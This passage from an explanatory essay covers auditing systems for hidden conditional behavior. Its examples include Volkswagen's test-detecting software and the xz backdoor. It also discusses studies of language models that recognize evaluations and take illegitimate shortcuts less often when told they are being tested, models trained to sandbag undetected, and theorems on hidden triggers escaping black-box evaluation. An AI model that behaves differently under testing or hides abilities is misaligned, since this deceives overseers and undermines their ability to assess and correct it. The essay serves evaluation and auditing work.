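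But the second argument is right about most claims involving a whole program. The proofs for the 123 libraries succeeded partly because memory safety can be divided into small pieces, since a program is memory-safe if each of its memory accesses is legal. "The database always returns the right answer" is harder to divide, and somebody would first have to define the right answer for every query. The work on libsignal shows that AI can prove more ambitious claims, but cryptographers had already defined precisely what secrecy means. None of these projects verified all the behavior of a million-line program.

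Source code doesn't help much in checking a claim about how often a program fails in use, because that depends on what users do. It helps more with a claim that two versions are equivalent, since a reviewer can compare their code as well as their outputs, as Bun's reviewing agents did.

How much source code or weights help an auditor depends on whether the auditor can reason about one part of the system without knowing all the rest. Exactness alone is not enough, since a network's weights are just as exact as source code. Nor is source code always easier to check, as the parcel network with its four neurons is far easier to check than a program of a million lines. Programmers usually divide their programs into parts with separate purposes, although the divisions may be poor or a machine translation may obscure them. Researchers haven't found a comparable division for large networks.

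Many AI products combine a neural network with conventional code, and an auditor can use the code to establish limits on what the network can do. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds only through a function that rejects any refund above the price of the order. If an auditor proves that this function is correct and that the chatbot has no other way to pay out money, the proof covers every refund request the network could produce, even if the network behaves badly. It doesn't rule out the chatbot giving customers false information about their rights.

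## Searching for behavior that appears only under rare conditions

A system may behave well on nearly every input and badly when a particular condition holds. In FFmpeg, the condition was a frame with 65,536 slices. It arose by accident, but someone can also build in a condition on purpose. Auditors have the most difficulty when the condition is that nobody is testing the system.

### How many tests it takes to meet the condition

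Suppose the condition holds for a fraction e of the test inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − e, so m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. For a condition that holds once in 100,000 inputs, this gives:

| Tests (m) | Tests expected to meet the condition (m × e) | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
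| 460,000 | 4.6 | 1% |

For rare conditions, the chance depends almost entirely on the product m × e. The third row uses the same calculation as the 3/n limit for tests without a failure.

Here e is the condition's frequency in the tests, not in real use. If a system always recognizes a test and misbehaves only outside tests, e is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the behavior.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

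Regulators measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed profile, which in one American test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what the engine's computer will encounter.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured the exhaust of two models on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing its tests. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Almost any ordinary drive with measuring equipment would have revealed the excess emissions, which repeating the laboratory tests would never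 have shown.

The road measurements didn't show why emissions rose. The reason matters legally because the rules allow a car to reduce emission controls for certain purposes, such as protecting the engine from damage. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, but their makers claimed the software responsible was exempt.

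Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found the condition in Volkswagen's software by examining the program in the engine's computer and the documentation of its manufacturer, Bosch. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
at engine start:
    looks_like_test = temperatures and air pressure are normal

while driving:
    if time and distance fit none of the stored test profiles:
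        looks_like_test = false

if looks_like_test:  use the clean settings
otherwise:           use the road settings
```

Each profile has two curves, which give the shortest and longest distances a car in that test could have covered after a given time. The software assumes the car is being tested until the driving rules that out. If it mistakes a normal drive for a test, the car runs clean for longer, which doesn't expose the cheating. A car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered, so some versions from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating, also ruled out certain tests if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second.

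Bosch's documentation calls this the "customer-specific acoustic condition" and shows its diagram on page 3,102 of 8,771. The name gives a reader no reason to examine the diagram, so Contag and colleagues wrote a tool that ignores names. The tool searches for code that uses the time to look up values on two curves and compares both values with the distance driven. It then checks whether an official test fits between the curves. The tool took less than two minutes per program on average and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 924 versions.

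| Question | Road measurements | Code |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the cars emit in real use? | Measured directly | Not stated |
| When does the behavior change? | Only a guess from the trips tried | The exact curves, temperatures and steering angle |
| Which other versions have the condition? | One car at a time | Hundreds of versions, automatically |

The tool recognizes only defeat devices that use such curves. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found one without curves, which made the car clean a part of the exhaust system less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. They had to find it by reading the documentation. In both cases they knew what to look for, because measurements had already cast suspicion on the cars.

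Outsiders often can't get a vehicle's code, so *Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), proposes a seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests. One useful metamorphic test is to repeat the laboratory procedure with a change that shouldn't affect emissions, such as turning the steering wheel. A large rise in emissions would suggest that the software had been relying on the usual conditions to recognize the test.

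### The backdoor in xz

Outsiders had no access to Volkswagen's source code. In 2024, attackers hid a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in xz, a file-compression program whose code anyone could read. Some versions of Linux load xz's library when a server accepts remote logins.

Andres Freund, who was not a security researcher, noticed that logins used a lot of processor time. He reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor, instead of 0.3. The server refused an unknown user with the same message in both cases, so a test that checked only the message would have passed.

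Most of the malicious code was in two files that looked like test data for xz. In the first affected version, no test used them. The instruction that unpacked this code was missing from the public repository, where developers keep and review the source code, so looking there "doesn't reveal anything amiss" (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). The instruction appeared only in the release archives, the packages that Linux distributors download and build.

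Like Volkswagen's software, the backdoor checked the conditions it was running under and stayed inactive in some situations where an investigator might examine it. Freund found it by recording which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looking for the point where the two recordings diverged. An outsider who could only attempt logins would have known about the delay but not its cause.

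Access to source code helps only if the auditor reads everything that goes into the finished program, including build scripts and data files. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown the extra instruction, but legitimate archives often contain extra generated files too, so a reviewer would still have had to judge the differences. The fault in Bun's release build called for a similar check to confirm that the tested program is the one users get.

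### Models that recognize an evaluation

A language model can also detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a question from a well-known benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families scored highest in its family.

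Some of this may come from the choice of records. Simple chats made up 76 percent of the evaluations but only 56 percent of the real use, so a model could have scored 0.60 by calling every simple chat an evaluation and every other record real use. The style of the model that wrote a record also affected the scores. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound because recognizing a test when asked is easier than doing so unprompted in the middle of a task, though this assumes the models answered honestly.

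What matters more to an auditor is whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. This is how often they took the shortcut:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
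|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor who saw only the 7 percent figure might conclude that the newer model had become honest. The experiment covers one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the method is sound. It's the same kind of metamorphic test as turning the steering wheel, and an auditor can run it without access to the weights.

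Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is less reliable. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 says that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect of test awareness.

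Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to suppress the internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which suppressing these signs made a model's outputs more like those in real use. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested.

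### Auditors against models that hide an ability

A model can also do worse on a test on purpose, which is hard to notice because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. For one question in the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, models had to count the musical instruments in a list, and the right answer was 11. A model that was hiding its ability answered 8, with reasoning much like that of a weaker model, which answered 6.

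One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret signal. The team used the signal to prove that these two could do better. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. An auditing team then had 160 hours to find the underperformers by reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it would deploy only one model, which was an underperformer.

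The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance. Training on a single correct example exposed the underperformer that the team had missed before. Such training can bring out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improves honest models too.

In the first round, the auditors would have made better predictions if they had trusted the probes more. In the second, they ran out of time before trying a training task on the other underperformer, and only a later analysis showed that that task would have worked.

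White-box access was therefore useful but not conclusive. The study covered only five models and one team of auditors, so it is weak evidence about detection rates in general. The models had also learned to underperform directly from training examples. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides to underperform through its own reasoning could be easier to catch, because it might reveal its plan, or harder, because it might adapt. Training on a correct example is still a practical precaution for a developer who mainly wants to know a model's full ability, since it works even if no one has determined whether the model was holding back.

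### What the theorems on black-box evaluation prove

In February 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gave mathematical limits for this problem. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when a hidden condition holds. The condition holds for at most a share ε of the evaluation prompts and at least a share δ of the prompts in real use. When it holds, the unsafe model's outputs are more harmful by an amount L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

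An auditor draws m random evaluation prompts and estimates the harm in real use. The first theorem says that for at least one of the two models, the average error is at least

```
(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m
```

Suppose the condition holds for one in 100,000 evaluation prompts but 10 percent of prompts in real use, and the unsafe model always does harm when it holds. After 10,000 evaluation prompts, there is a 90 percent chance that the unsafe model's record is identical to the one the safe model would have produced. The true harm rate in real use is 0 for the safe model and 10 percent for the unsafe one. An estimate of 0 would be 10 points too low for the unsafe model, and an estimate of 5 percent would be off by 5 points for both. The theorem guarantees an average error of at least 2.3 points.

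The expected exposure, m × ε, is only 0.1 in this example. Using 300,000 prompts would raise it to 3 and lower the guaranteed error to about 0.1 points. The theorem therefore implies that black-box evaluation fails when the evaluation is very unlikely to meet the condition, not that it always fails.

A second theorem allows the auditor to choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, as red-teamers do. It assumes that the condition is scattered over the inputs so that earlier answers don't help the auditor find it. The auditor's chance of finding it is then at most m × ε. But the guaranteed error in the example is only about two in a million, because a condition scattered this way is on average just as rare in real use as in the evaluation. This theorem alone therefore doesn't show that such an auditor can miss a danger that is common in real use. In practice, related prompts often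 produce related failures, so red-teamers can use one failure to look for others.

The third result does cover a common danger, but it depends on the standard, unproven assumption from cryptography that some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if such a function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can make every input in real use meet this condition. An auditor without it has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. The auditor must also be unable to calculate the function forward, because otherwise they could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the behavior.

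The paper's final theorem concerns an auditor who can look inside the model with a probe that detects the hidden condition. The number of samples needed no longer depends on ε. It is

```
18 / (γ² × r²) × ln(12 / η)
```

where r is the permitted error, η is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and γ measures the probe's quality, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe. For a probe that is right 90 percent of the time in both directions, γ is 0.8. To estimate the harm within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the formula asks for about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from the evaluation.

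The theorem is a weaker argument for white-box access than it seems, because it gives the white-box auditor samples from real use, which the black-box auditor in the first theorem didn't have. By a standard formula, 738 such samples are enough to estimate the harm rate with the same precision without a probe, if the auditor can reliably judge the outputs. The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows the probe's accuracy, which is hard to determine without known examples of the hidden condition. A probe is more valuable where the outputs are hard to judge, or where the auditor wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

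### The same limits for programs

The proofs treat the system as a function from inputs to outputs and use nothing specific to neural networks, so they apply equally to black-box tests of programs. Volkswagen's software is a nearly perfect example, with ε at zero in the laboratory and δ close to 1 on the road. The theorems concern the worst case and, according to the paper, don't imply that typical trained models contain such conditions. They don't imply that typical programs contain them either.

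The difference appears when the auditor can look inside. In a program, the cryptographic construction would lose much of its protection, because someone with the source code could calculate the function forward and trigger the behavior. A programmer could prevent this by storing only a scrambled version of a secret message:

```
if hash(message) == stored_value:
    open_access()
```

If `hash` is practically impossible to reverse, neither a reader nor a solver can find the message that grants access. But the reader can still see that such a message exists, and can replace the condition with `true` to test what happens next.

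In source code, a condition is usually an expression that somebody can find. A tool can list every decision in a million-line program, and a coverage report shows which outcomes of those decisions the tests never produced. A coverage report from a laboratory test of Volkswagen's software should have shown that the road settings were never used.

This doesn't always work. A condition may have a misleading name, like Volkswagen's, or come from a data file, like most of the backdoor in xz. There may be no such expression to find, as with FFmpeg's fault. And a list of many thousands of decisions is useful only if someone can pick out the suspicious ones.

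Researchers have no agreed place to look for a condition in a network's weights, and the condition may depend on many weights that also serve other purposes. Probes work best when the auditor already suspects a particular condition and can supply examples of it, as with test awareness. If the condition is unknown, a search that finds nothing may mean that the network has no such condition or that the auditor searched for the wrong thing.
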